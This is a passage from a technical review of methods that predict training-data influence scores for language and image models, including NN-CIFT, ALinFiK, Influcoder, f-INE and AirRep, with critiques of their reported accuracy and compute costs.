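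The 500 runs are about three times as many as Chai and colleagues recorded for fine-tuning. Each run processes 384 examples, for a total of 192,000. That is about twice the size of the team's original dataset, but the model is much smaller. The researchers would need to measure the test losses only at the end of each run, which avoids most of the usual recording work.

A first check could use the released logs, which would take less compute. Because the simulator learns from individual steps, a researcher could hold out 20 examples and fit GPTfluence only to the steps whose batches contain none of them. With batches of four, about two-thirds of the steps would remain. The logs can't supply whole runs that omit a chosen group of examples, because each fine-tuning run uses 128 of the 200 examples in its pool. The chance that a run omits ten particular examples is about 1 in 40,000.

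The researcher would then predict the change in test loss on the other third twice, once with the *A* and *B* that GPTfluence computes from the held-out texts and once with the average *A* and *B* for familiar examples. The optimizer carries part of each update into later steps, so the held-out examples would still slightly affect the fitting data. This would, if anything, favor GPTfluence. If the text-based values predicted the changes no better than the averages did, there would be little reason to do the 500 runs.

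## Predicting one influence score from a small labelled sample

GPTfluence predicts the loss at every step of a run, so small errors in its slope compound over hundreds of steps. A team that only wants to rank new examples can skip the simulation and predict a single score for each one. The team scores a small sample with a compute-intensive method, uses those scores as labels to train a small network that predicts a score from the text, and applies the network to everything else.

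The team in the running example already has influence scores for its 100,000 old examples, and these can serve as labels. Predicting scores could save the most computation on the pool of 100 million examples. Labelling 5,000 of those examples with one gradient each takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and running the whole pool through an encoder as small as GPTfluence's takes about 10¹⁸. Computing a gradient for every example in the pool would take 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 2,000 times as many as the labelling and encoding combined.

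The idea comes from data valuation, which measures how much each training example adds to a model's overall accuracy. In 2020, Amirata Ghorbani, Michael Kim and James Zou averaged this value over random datasets, so that examples outside the training set also had a well-defined value, and predicted the values with supervised learning. Jinsung Yoon, Sercan Arik and Tomas Pfister applied reinforcement learning to data valuation in the same year. The early supervised predictors used nearly exact labels, which take too much computation to produce for large datasets. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels that take little computation can be enough.

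### Why noisy labels can work

Let *a* be the true score of an example, and let its label be *a* + *e*, where the noise *e* averages to zero. If the network predicts *p*, its average squared error against fresh labels is:

average of (*p* − *a* − *e*)² = (*p* − *a*)² − 2(*p* − *a*) × (average of *e*) + (average of *e*²)

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. That leaves:

(*p* − *a*)² + (variance of the noise)

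The network can't change the second term, so it minimizes the error against noisy labels by predicting the true score. Suppose the true score is 2 and the label is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Predicting 2 gives an average squared error of 4, and predicting 3 gives 5.

Each example usually has only one label. The network can still average out the noise if similar examples have similar true scores, because it fits all their labels together. If it memorized every label, its predictions would be as noisy as the labels.

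Noisier labels require more labelled examples. For a linear predictor, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error that grows with the variance of the noise and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, each of which uses a fresh label. Once noise dominates the bound, doubling the noise's standard deviation increases the number of labels needed for the same bound about fourfold.

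Collecting more labels doesn't reduce systematic error. If the labels in the example above are 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 4, the best prediction is 3, however many labels the team collects. When Covert and colleagues predicted how much each part of an image affects a classifier's output, they got good results with two estimators that had little or no bias and poor results with a biased one. Gradient scores can differ systematically from the effects of retraining, and a network trained on them will reproduce that difference.

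### Results on data valuation

The main data-valuation experiments use Data Shapley, which defines the value of a training example *z* as:

average over subset sizes *k* of the average over subsets *T* of size *k* of [accuracy(*T* with *z*) − accuracy(*T*)]

Computing the score exactly would mean training on every possible subset. Training on a few random subsets gives an estimate that is noisy but right on average, as the argument requires. Covert and colleagues compared both the labels and the network's predictions with nearly exact values computed from 10,000 samples per example.

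On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, the predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the nearly exact values when each label came from 50 samples. The network improved only slightly on the labels with 250 examples, but much more with 10,000.

The experiment most relevant to the team uses CIFAR-10 and the version of the value that applies outside the training set. With five samples per label, the correlation with the nearly exact values was 0.58 for the labels and 0.81 for the predictions. Accuracy was only slightly lower on images that the network had not trained on. About 1,000 labelled images were enough to reduce the squared error, and about 5,000 to improve the correlation.

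This is much better evidence about unseen examples than GPTfluence's tests, but the task is easier. The unseen images come from the same dataset as the labelled ones. The value concerns overall accuracy, not the loss on one test example, and the experiment adds images to fairly small training sets, where each one matters more. The noise was also moderate. If the noise was independent of the true values, a correlation of 0.58 implies that its variance was only about twice that of the true values.

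The network also avoids one weakness of GPTfluence. It outputs a value for each class and uses the one that matches the image's label, so it can give the same image very different values depending on whether the label is right. Its predictions identified mislabelled examples more reliably than the noisy estimates it learned from.

Covert and colleagues point out that the weights in a datamodel also have unbiased estimates that take little compute. A network could therefore learn to predict the influence of a new example on one test example, but they leave this for future work.

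### NN-CIFT and its four kinds of label

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data*, apply the approach to language models. Their method, NN-CIFT, has three steps:

1. Choose 5% of the training examples and 5% of the test examples at random, and score every pair with an expensive method. With 15,000 training and 5,000 test examples, this gives 187,500 labelled pairs, or 0.25% of the total.
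2. Train a network on these pairs and use it to score the rest. The input is the embeddings of the two texts, 1,024 numbers each. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and outputs a score between 0 and 1.
3. Give the scores to the selection algorithm that normally accompanies the expensive method, and fine-tune on the examples it selects.

The network has 204,900 parameters, about 0.003% as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave out the embedding model, which has over 300 million parameters, because many teams compute embeddings for other purposes anyway. Computing embeddings for the team's 10,000 new examples would take roughly 1/70 of the operations needed to compute gradients.

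The network can only reproduce its labels, and Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür use four very different kinds:

| Method | What the label measures | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | Cosine similarity of the two examples' gradients | Gradients |
| DELIFT | Change in the model's prediction of the test answer when the training example is in the prompt | Prompting |
| DELIFT (SE) | Cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings | Text similarity |
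| SelectIT | The model's uncertainty about the training example, whatever the test example | Prompting |

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. LESS, a variant of TracIn, is the only one of the four that estimates an effect of training. The team could use perfect predictions of DELIFT's scores to find the examples that help in a prompt, but those may not be the ones that help in training.

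Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür report prediction errors only for DELIFT's labels. The average squared error is 0.067, about the same for new examples as for familiar ones. The typical error is about 0.26, a quarter of the network's output range. They compare this with predicting zero and with guessing at random, but not with predicting the average score. If the true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an average squared error of 0.083. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür say the real scores are mostly similar to each other, so predicting the average might do better than that, and perhaps better than the network. In a separate comparison of embedding models, the network's error was 0.051 on the pairs it trained on and 0.084 on pairs in which both examples were new.

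### What NN-CIFT saves

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür report that NN-CIFT reduces scoring time by 77–99%. With Llama 3.1 8B and the MixInstruct dataset, the time falls from 68,076 to 217 seconds for DELIFT and from 10,843 to 74 seconds for LESS.

The reported time saving for LESS looks too large. All the reported NN-CIFT times match 0.25% of the original method's time plus about 47 seconds. This is right for DELIFT, which runs the model on every pair, because 5% of the examples form 0.25% of the pairs. But LESS computes one gradient per example, and comparing the gradients afterwards takes little compute, so labelling 5% of the examples takes about 5% of the original time. The total would then be about 590 seconds, still a saving of about 95%.

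The low end of the range comes from DELIFT (SE), where the network serves little purpose. Once the embeddings are available, computing their cosine similarity takes about 1,000 multiplications, while running the network takes about 200,000. The apparent saving probably arises because the comparison counts the work of computing embeddings for the original method but not for NN-CIFT.

For the fine-tuning tests, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür selected 30% of the training data. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, after fine-tuning. In the last column, the original method computed its scores with DistilGPT2, a language model with 88 million parameters.

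| Method | Original scores | NN-CIFT's predictions | Scores from DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectIT | 73.0 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| LESS | 76.7 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| DELIFT (SE) | 79.8 | 79.8 | 76.1 |
| DELIFT | 83.1 | 83.6 | 78.5 |

Random selection gave 71.9, and training on all the data gave 81.6. The network must therefore have learned something useful from DELIFT's labels, despite its large prediction error. Recognizing the few pairs with unusual scores may be enough, since the selection algorithm also aims for a representative set and many different sets may work equally well. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür assume that the original and predicted scores select mostly the same examples, but they don't report the overlap. Each result also comes from a single run.

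### ALinFiK and future influence

A company that sells data may want to price it before the buyer trains on it. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ALinFiK*, estimate what they call future influence from an early checkpoint. For *m* test examples, the score of a training example *z* is:

LinFiK(*z*) = [*g*(*z*)·*g*(*t*₁) + … + *g*(*z*)·*g*(*t*ₘ)] / *m*

This is TracIn at a single checkpoint, without the learning rate and averaged over the test examples. It predicts future influence only if gradients early in training resemble later ones.

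Pan and colleagues found that, in Pythia models, the cosine similarity between an example's gradients at consecutive checkpoints was close to 1 by step 50,000. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the same example in a random pair usually had the larger gradient from step 5,000 to step 100,000.

The similarity of consecutive checkpoints is weak evidence about distant ones, because small changes in direction add up. If the cosine is 0.99 over each of 90 intervals and the changes are unrelated, it is only about 0.4 between the first checkpoint and the last. Garima and colleagues found different mislabelled images with early checkpoints than with late ones, which is another reason for caution. MATES, described in *DAiSy* (2026), depends less on checkpoints staying similar because it refits its predictor at intervals during pretraining.

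Pan and colleagues avoid computing a gradient for every training example by scoring 5,000 of them and training BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, to predict the score from the text. Their predictor, ALinFiK, gives each training example one score for the whole test set, so a team that changes its test set has to collect new labels.

The main experiment adds 5,000 artificial examples to 52,000 ordinary instructions. Each artificial instruction starts with "Howdy!" and has a piece of science fiction as its answer. The test set consists of 100 more examples of this kind, so a good method should rank the artificial examples highest. The table shows how many are in each method's top 5,000:

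| Large model | ALinFiK | RapidIn | LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 3,310 | 3,142 | 3,512 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3,564 | 3,272 | out of memory |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 3,035 | 2,967 | out of memory |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3,753 | out of memory | out of memory |

ALinFiK computes its labels with the same gradient compression as RapidIn. Models fine-tuned on the examples ALinFiK selected took six epochs to respond to "Howdy!" with science fiction at least 90% of the time, compared with 35 epochs for models fine-tuned on randomly selected examples.

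This is an easy test of generalization. A random sample of 5,000 would include about 440 of the artificial examples, enough for the predictor to learn that "Howdy!" goes with a high score. Checking only the first word would find all 5,000 artificial examples. ALinFiK's small lead over RapidIn could mean that the predictor averages out noise in its labels, as would be expected from Covert and colleagues' argument.

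A second experiment is more informative because it involves retraining. Pan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and retrained Llama 3.2 1B five times. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing a random 10% raised perplexity from 19.660 to 19.679. Removing ALinFiK's choices raised it to 19.717, about three times the increase, and removing RapidIn's raised it to 19.715. The predicted scores therefore identified examples that mattered more than average. Pan and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so the difference between ALinFiK and RapidIn may be due to chance.

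ALinFiK's reported running time in the "Howdy!" experiment is 0.2 hours for every model from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so it probably excludes the time spent computing labels, which is longer for larger models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, RapidIn took 12.5 hours on all 57,000 examples. At that rate, 5,000 labels would take about 1.1 hours. Adding this to the 0.2 hours would make ALinFiK about 10 times as fast as RapidIn, instead of 60.

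### Predictors from 2026

In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) measure how well a predictor ranks training examples, which is what the team most needs a predictor to get right. Their labels are cosine similarities between gradients, which are computed only for a small set of parameters added to the language model. They train an encoder with as few as 68 million parameters to place two texts close together when their gradients are similar. A new example then needs one pass through the encoder to produce an embedding, which can be compared with that of any test example.

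Influcoder scored examples 18 times as fast as LoGra with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the large model, and 35 times as fast with the 4-billion-parameter version. Another way to save compute is to calculate the gradients in a smaller language model, as in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), but that still takes a gradient for every new example. Influcoder ranked examples more accurately than the smaller models did once it had about 300 labelled examples.

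On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Influcoder took less total time than LESS after 7,100 examples and less than LoGra after 25,000, including the time needed to collect labels and train the encoder. By those figures, the team's first delivery of 10,000 examples would justify replacing LESS, but it would take three deliveries to justify replacing LoGra.

Kachler and colleagues also searched for 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000, none of which they had used to train the encoder. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every toxic example ranks above every harmless one. Influcoder scored 0.646, compared with 0.659 for LESS and 0.544 for the same encoder without training on influence. So the encoder learned something from the gradient labels beyond ordinary text similarity. But new examples have to resemble the labelled ones for the predictions to be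 accurate. In another experiment, the rank correlation between predicted and gradient-based scores was 0.60 on the data source used for training and 0.06 on web text.

Researchers have built similar predictors for image generators. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trains an embedding on scores from a slow method based on unlearning, in which a model partly forgets an image. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) train a small network, TIDE, on gradient scores. TIDE takes the image generator's internal activations as input, so it has information about the generator that a text encoder lacks.

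To test TIDE, Liu and colleagues removed the training images with the highest scores, retrained, and measured how much the generated images changed. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than removing random images and 1 is perfect, TIDE scored 0.858 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.835 for the gradient method that supplied its labels. On two other datasets, TIDE scored about 0.04 lower than the gradient method. TIDE learns from the same training images it later ranks, so only the generated images are new in this test. Scoring a new training image would also require a forward pass through the large model.

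A predictor that reproduces gradient scores perfectly can still lead to poor selections. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), selecting the examples with the highest exact scores gave an accuracy of 0.263 on GSM8K, compared with 0.389 for random selection. All 1,000 selected examples came from GSM8K's own training data, and their prompts fell within a narrow range of lengths. The same scores gave much better results with a rule that spread the selection across different groups of examples. Predicted scores need a similar rule, because the predictor scores each example separately and so doesn't account for redundancy between high-scoring examples.

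### Randomness between training runs

These predictors all learn a single number for each example or pair of examples, but an example's effect varies between training runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) describes two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, yet a team that trains once would prefer to remove the first, and a team that trains many times and keeps the best model would prefer to remove the second.

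Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell, from a model's results, whether its training data included the example. They prove that for training with many similar steps, this approaches the problem of distinguishing two normal distributions with the same spread. One number, *μ*, then describes the influence. Apart from its sign, it is:

*μ* = (difference between the average results with and without the example) / (standard deviation between runs)

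A label from retraining can be noisy. With *n* runs on each side, the standard error of the estimated *μ* is √(2/*n*). If *μ* is 0.1, it takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error. With 50 runs on each side, an effect below about 0.4 can't be reliably distinguished from zero.

Covert and colleagues' argument still applies to such labels, but their noise can be much harder to average out. Suppose the true values of *μ* have a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, and each label compares one run with the example and one without. The variance of the noise is then 200 times that of the true values, compared with about twice in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The network would have to average over about 200 examples with nearly the same true effect to make the two variances equal. Even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.07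 with the labels, so the team would need a small set of much more accurate labels to test its predictor.

Gradient labels don't require retraining, but they also depend on the run. When Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two images of the digit 1 in MNIST, the influence score of one of them changed greatly. Their method, f-INE, takes gradients from many checkpoints of one run and compares their whole distribution with and without the example in the batch. On Llama 3.1 8B, its scores varied 64% less between three training seeds than those of LESS, relative to their average size. In a dataset with 50 planted instructions biased against one politician, f-INE ranked more than 60% of them in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS.

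Scores from f-INE would therefore be steadier labels, but they take more computation, since the main experiments use 100 checkpoints. They may also systematically overstate weak influences, because the method calculates *μ* at many thresholds and keeps the value furthest from zero, which chance variation tends to inflate. A network trained on these scores would learn to overstate weak influences too.

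A precaution that takes less compute is to split the labelled sample into parts and compute the labels for each part from a different training run. If every label comes from one run, the network will learn any peculiarity of that run that affects similar examples in the same way. With several runs, some of these errors become noise that the network can average out. The team computes the same number of gradients but has to train more than one model.

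## Embeddings trained on the results of retraining, and when they save compute

Most of the predictors above learn from gradient scores because the effect of a single example is hard to measure by retraining. Sun and colleagues instead trained AirRep on the results of retraining, measuring the combined effect of 1,000 examples at a time. Suppose the effects of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 1. If the effects add up, the effect of a random set of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about √1,000 × 0.1, or 3.2, which is well above the noise. But each measurement covers 1,000 examples, so the encoder needs results from many sets to learn which kinds of text made the difference.

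### From fine-tuned models to embeddings

The method has five steps:

1. From a large dataset, draw 10,000 held-out examples and a separate pool of 100,000 training examples. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from the pool.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on each subset for two epochs. Record the loss of each resulting model on the held-out examples.
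3. For each held-out example, subtract its average loss over the 100 models, divide by the variance and reverse the sign. The result, *r*, is high for subsets that helped.
4. Repeat these steps with new draws until there are 100 groups of 100 subsets, or 10,000 fine-tuned models.
5. Train a small encoder so that its scores put the subsets in the same order as *r*.

The encoder starts as GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model with 30 million parameters. It turns each text into 384 numbers. Sun and colleagues trained one version on FLAN and another on UltraChat, a large set of conversations.

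Write *E*(*t*) for the embedding of a test example and *E*(*z*ᵢ) for that of a training example. Their dot product, *s*ᵢ, is the training example's individual score. The score of a whole set *S* is:

*f*(*t*, *S*) = *E*(*t*) · [*α*₁*E*(*z*₁) + … + *α*ₙ*E*(*z*ₙ)] = *α*₁*s*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*s*ₙ

*α*ᵢ = exp(|*s*ᵢ|) / [exp(|*s*₁|) + … + exp(|*s*ₙ|)]

The weights *α* add up to 1. Examples with strong scores in either direction get more weight than examples that are irrelevant to the test example. Sun and colleagues call this attention-based pooling.

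Training compares pairs of subsets. If subset *i* helped a test example more than subset *j* did, the pair contributes:

−*w* × log *σ*(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)

Here *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns the difference in scores into a probability that *i* is better. The weight *w* is the gap *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, capped at 5. If the gap is below 0.1, the weight is zero, because noise could easily have put the two subsets in the wrong order. For a gap of 1, scoring the better subset higher by 0.5 contributes 0.47 to the loss, and scoring it lower by 0.5 contributes 0.97.

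Step 3 is meant to put all test examples on a similar scale. That requires dividing by the standard deviation, which the printed formula does not do. If the code follows the formula, test examples whose loss hardly varies get the largest gaps and therefore the most weight, even though much of that variation may be noise.

### How the rest of the set changes an example's influence

Suppose two training examples have individual scores of 2 and 0. The first has a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, so the set scores 1.76. The table shows the effect of changing the set.

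| Individual scores in the set | Sum | Plain average | AirRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 1.50 | 1.91 |

Adding a duplicate of the first example doubles the sum but raises AirRep's score only from 1.76 to 1.87. In general, adding an example with score *s* to a set with score *f* changes the set's score by:

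*w*(*s* − *f*) / (*W* + *w*)

In this formula, *w* is exp(|*s*|), and *W* is the sum of *w* over the examples already in the set. An example's influence therefore depends on the rest of the set, and is positive only if the example scores higher than the set does.

This reproduces a pattern described earlier, in which a group's influence is greater than the sum of its members' separate influences. For example, a set of 1,000 might contain 100 examples that score 2 and 900 that score 0. Replacing one of the 100 with an example that scores 0 lowers the set's score by 0.0055, so a hundred such effects add up to 0.55. Replacing all 100 at once lowers the score by 0.90.

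But the pooling can't recognize a duplicate, because its weights depend only on each training example's similarity to the test example. A second example that scores 2 is treated the same whether it copies the first or teaches something quite different. Sun and colleagues motivate the design with a more exact influence function for groups, in which the weights depend on how each training example's gradient aligns with those of the others. They describe AirRep's pooling as a simplified version of this function, and it omits the comparison among training examples.

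Because the score is an average, it also doesn't account for the benefit of more data. A set of 2,000 examples with the same mix of scores as a set of 1,000 gets the same score. AirRep therefore suits comparisons between sets of equal size. Sun and colleagues found that it beat LoGra at several set sizes, although they trained it only on sets of 1,000.

### Results on data kept out of training

Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four datasets that they had not used to train it. The table gives LDS multiplied by 100, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the fine-tuned model.

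| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |
| LoGra, large | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| LoGra, small | 1,152 | 13.32 | 6.87 | 10.16 | 24.76 | 13.78 |
| GTE-Small, untrained for influence | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |

AirRep scored highest on every dataset and used 1/48 as much storage as the larger LoGra. But nearly all of its lead comes from Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers, and SafeRLHF, in which each answer has a safety label. The two methods score almost the same on FLAN and Tulu, a mixture of instruction datasets.

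These tests are much more informative about unseen examples than GPTfluence's, because they compare the effects of different training sets. The FLAN test uses new examples from the collection used to train the encoder. The other three apparently use the encoder trained on UltraChat, so their examples are new and also come from a different source.

In an ablation, most of the improvement came from training the encoder. Training it with a plain average instead of attention-based pooling raised the average LDS from 7.65 to 19.82, and the attention-based pooling added the remaining 6.41. Applying the same kind of pooling to LoGra's scores made little difference.

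For scores on single examples, the figure to compare with LoGra's 18.45 is 19.82. This is because LDS as Park and colleagues defined it adds up individual scores, and for sets of equal size, adding and averaging give the same order. The 26.23 comes from direct predictions for whole subsets, like those in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. Sun and colleagues say that training with the pooling also improves the underlying embeddings, so the final encoder's individual scores may do somewhat better than 19.82. Even so, AirRep's advantage on single examples is probably much smaller than the headline result suggests.

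The gradient methods could also have scored higher. Sun and colleagues used one checkpoint for each method, although TracIn and LESS normally combine several, and averaging scores over several models removes some of their noise. Under a formula from Vary and colleagues, averaging over five sets of scores multiplies the correlation by √(2/1.2), or 1.29, if the noise in one set has the same variance as the signal. That would raise LoGra's score from 18.45 to about 24 but use five times the compute.

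AirRep also worked for models not used in its training. The encoder was trained using only Qwen2.5-0.5B, but on FLAN it predicted the results of fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient methods. It also beat LoGra on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from a different developer, even when LoGra used the Llama model's own gradients. AirRep gives a text the same embedding whatever the target model, so it can transfer only to the extent that the same data help different models.

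### What a correlation of 0.26 is good for

Vary and colleagues found that predicted and actual results across subsets are close to jointly normal, so these correlations can be converted into the chance of picking the better of two random subsets for one test example. An LDS of 0.26 corresponds to about 59%, LoGra's 0.18 to 56%, and AirRep's 0.46 on SafeRLHF to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

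That is poor for a single comparison but useful when there are many candidates. Choosing the best-scoring of 100 subsets would give a loss about 0.7 standard deviations below average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect predictor. A team could reasonably use such scores to choose training data, as long as it doesn't expect to find the best available set.

The true correlations are probably higher, because Sun and colleagues describe only one training run per subset, and noise in the resulting losses lowers the measured correlations. They don't report how much the loss varies between runs on the same data. In Vary and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the variance of the noise was 0.39 times that of the signal. With that much noise, a perfect predictor would score 0.85, and AirRep's average would rise to 0.31 if the noise were removed. With the much noisier training of Vary and colleagues'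 image classifier, AirRep's average would rise to 0.55. They also describe a bias from using a limited number of subsets, but it is only about 1% with 100 subsets. Noise lowers every method's score on a dataset by the same factor, so it can't explain why AirRep beats LoGra, but it may explain part of the gap between scores on Tulu and SafeRLHF.

These results don't justify tracing one answer to one training example, because the scores are averages over test examples and concern random sets of 1,000, in which errors about individual examples can cancel out. The tail-patch score is a more direct check. It measures how much one training step on the highest-ranked examples improves the model's prediction on the test example. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, found that methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, except for RepSim, which compares texts by their similarity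 in the model's internal states. AirRep also relies on similarity between embeddings, so its LDS may not guarantee that its top-ranked examples are the right ones.

### Choosing data and matching labels

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data for each of the 66 tasks in FLAN. They ranked 100,000 training examples for every test example in a task, kept each training example's best rank across the test examples, and fine-tuned on the top 1,000. They measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

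With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average score over the 66 tasks was 49.8 for AirRep and 49.9 for LoGra. *STRIDE*, which follows the same procedure, lists 43.0 for random selection and 49.5 for TF-IDF, a simple measure of shared words. Most tasks have about 100 test examples, so the sampling error of each average is roughly half a point, and the differences among AirRep, LoGra and TF-IDF could be due to chance. Selecting data with AirRep takes less compute than with the gradient methods, because it needs only a pass through a small encoder, while selection with the gradient methods took longer than training on all the data.

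These methods select equally useful data despite their very different LDS results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, not including AirRep, on seven fine-tuned models. They found little agreement between the full rankings from gradients and those from text similarity. They suggest that the methods perform alike because they agree on which of two examples matters more. To test this, they predicted one method's choice from the difference between another method's two scores, using a single fitted weight. The accuracy of these predictions depends almost entirely on Kendall's rank correlation between the two methods, so the test adds little independent evidence. A simpler explanation is that many different selections of 1,000 relevant examples train a model about equally well.

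In another test, Sun and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring training example had the same label as the test example. For FLAN the label was the task, for Tulu it was the source dataset, and for SafeRLHF it was whether the answer was safe.

| Method | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 86.41% | 88.20% | 87.20% |
| LoGra, large | 85.44% | 86.00% | 83.20% |
| GTE-Small, untrained for influence | 50.59% | 76.60% | 90.60% |

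AirRep learned to group texts by task without seeing any task labels, but the untrained encoder did better on safety labels. Sun and colleagues attribute this to UltraChat, which has no harmful content, so the encoder couldn't learn the distinction from it. The gap is only 17 of 500 test examples, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

AirRep nevertheless had a higher LDS than the untrained encoder on the same dataset, 46.08 compared with 26.80. Matching labels and predicting influence are different tasks, because an unsafe training example can affect the loss on a safe answer, for instance by teaching the model the same topic or format. The encoder with the better LDS therefore won't necessarily find more harmful examples.

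### Independent tests

Sun and colleagues examined only fine-tuning, but *STRIDE* includes tests on the pretraining of small language models, with 256 subsets and 500 test examples for each model. The table again gives LDS multiplied by 100.

| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 15.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| AirRep, trained for this task | 14.1 | 15.9 | 14.4 |
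| LoGra | 11.3 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| AirRep, existing encoder | 11.1 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| GTE | 10.1 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

The existing AirRep encoder was only about one point better than GTE, whereas it was nearly 19 points better in Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Training it for the new task added about three points. So the accuracy on instruction data doesn't carry over to pretraining, and a team working on pretraining would need to do new training runs.

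*STRIDE* also reports that AirRep took 105 to 116 hours and was not feasible for the largest model, which has 1.38 billion parameters. That time is hard to reconcile with the three hours listed for GTE, because AirRep's encoder is GTE-Small with one extra matrix. The difference may come from the implementation, so the reported time is weak evidence that AirRep is slow. *STRIDE*'s fine-tuning results don't establish whether AirRep is slow either, because their AirRep scores are identical to the published ones and so are evidently not a replication.

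Another experiment tested whether AirRep detects an effect on the model or only a resemblance between texts. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on web text that contained leaked copies of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. AirRep placed the leaked copy among its top 10 results for 92% of the 405 leaked problems. The rate was 90% for problems the model had memorized and 94% for the rest.

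AirRep couldn't have distinguished the two groups, because its inputs include no information about the particular model. Its scores for the second group could still be right, since a leaked copy may reduce the loss on a problem without leading to a correct answer. But a high score shows only that texts of this kind tend to help on tests of that kind. Finding out what a particular model learned from a particular document requires a method that uses the model itself.

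### The break-even point

AirRep has a high fixed cost and a low cost per example, while LoGra is the reverse. If a method has a fixed cost *F* and a cost *c* for each example, scoring *n* examples costs *F* + *cn*. Setting the totals for AirRep and LoGra equal gives:

break-even *n* = (AirRep's fixed cost − LoGra's fixed cost) / (LoGra's cost per example − AirRep's cost per example)

Sun and colleagues report that both methods reach 475,000 examples in 5.6 GPU hours (hours of work by one processor, here an A100). In 24 GPU hours, AirRep handles over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. LoGra's two figures both imply about 84,000 examples per hour, so its fixed cost is negligible and a million examples take 11.8 hours. AirRep scores about 5.4 million per hour once it has its encoder, or 0.2 hours per million. At that speed the first 475,000 examples take about five minutes, which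 leaves 5.5 hours for the fixed cost:

5.5 / (11.8 − 0.2) = 0.47 million examples

This calculation uses a much weaker encoder than the one behind the main results. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 examples, a hundredth of the full amount, and chose it because it roughly matches the smaller LoGra, whose average LDS was 13.78. The full encoder took 20 hours of fine-tuning and 5 hours of encoder training on eight GPUs, a total of 200 GPU hours, so it breaks even at 200/11.6, or about 17 million examples.

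The table applies these rates to the team's possible jobs, with LoGra computing gradients in the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Examples to score | LoGra | AirRep, small training run | AirRep, full training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 minutes | 5.5 hours | 200 hours |
| 1 million | 12 hours | 5.7 hours | 200 hours |
| 100 million | 1,180 hours | 24 hours | 218 hours |

Training an encoder isn't worthwhile for one delivery of 10,000 examples, but for the pool of 100 million, even the full version takes less than a fifth of LoGra's time.

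The fixed computation may take more than 200 hours, because Sun and colleagues mention only fine-tuning, and not measuring the models, in their account of the 20 hours. Measuring each of the 10,000 models on 10,000 held-out examples takes 100 million forward passes. If those examples are as long as the training examples, this requires about 1.7 times as many operations as the fine-tuning. Adding these operations at the same speed would raise the total to about 470 hours and the break-even point to 40 million examples.

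Reusing an existing encoder can eliminate almost all of the team's upfront compute. The encoder could score the 10,000 new examples in a few seconds, and it works with any test example. However, it may not be accurate enough on the team's data. The evidence is encouraging for instruction data like Alpaca, but there is none for the legal contracts mentioned earlier.

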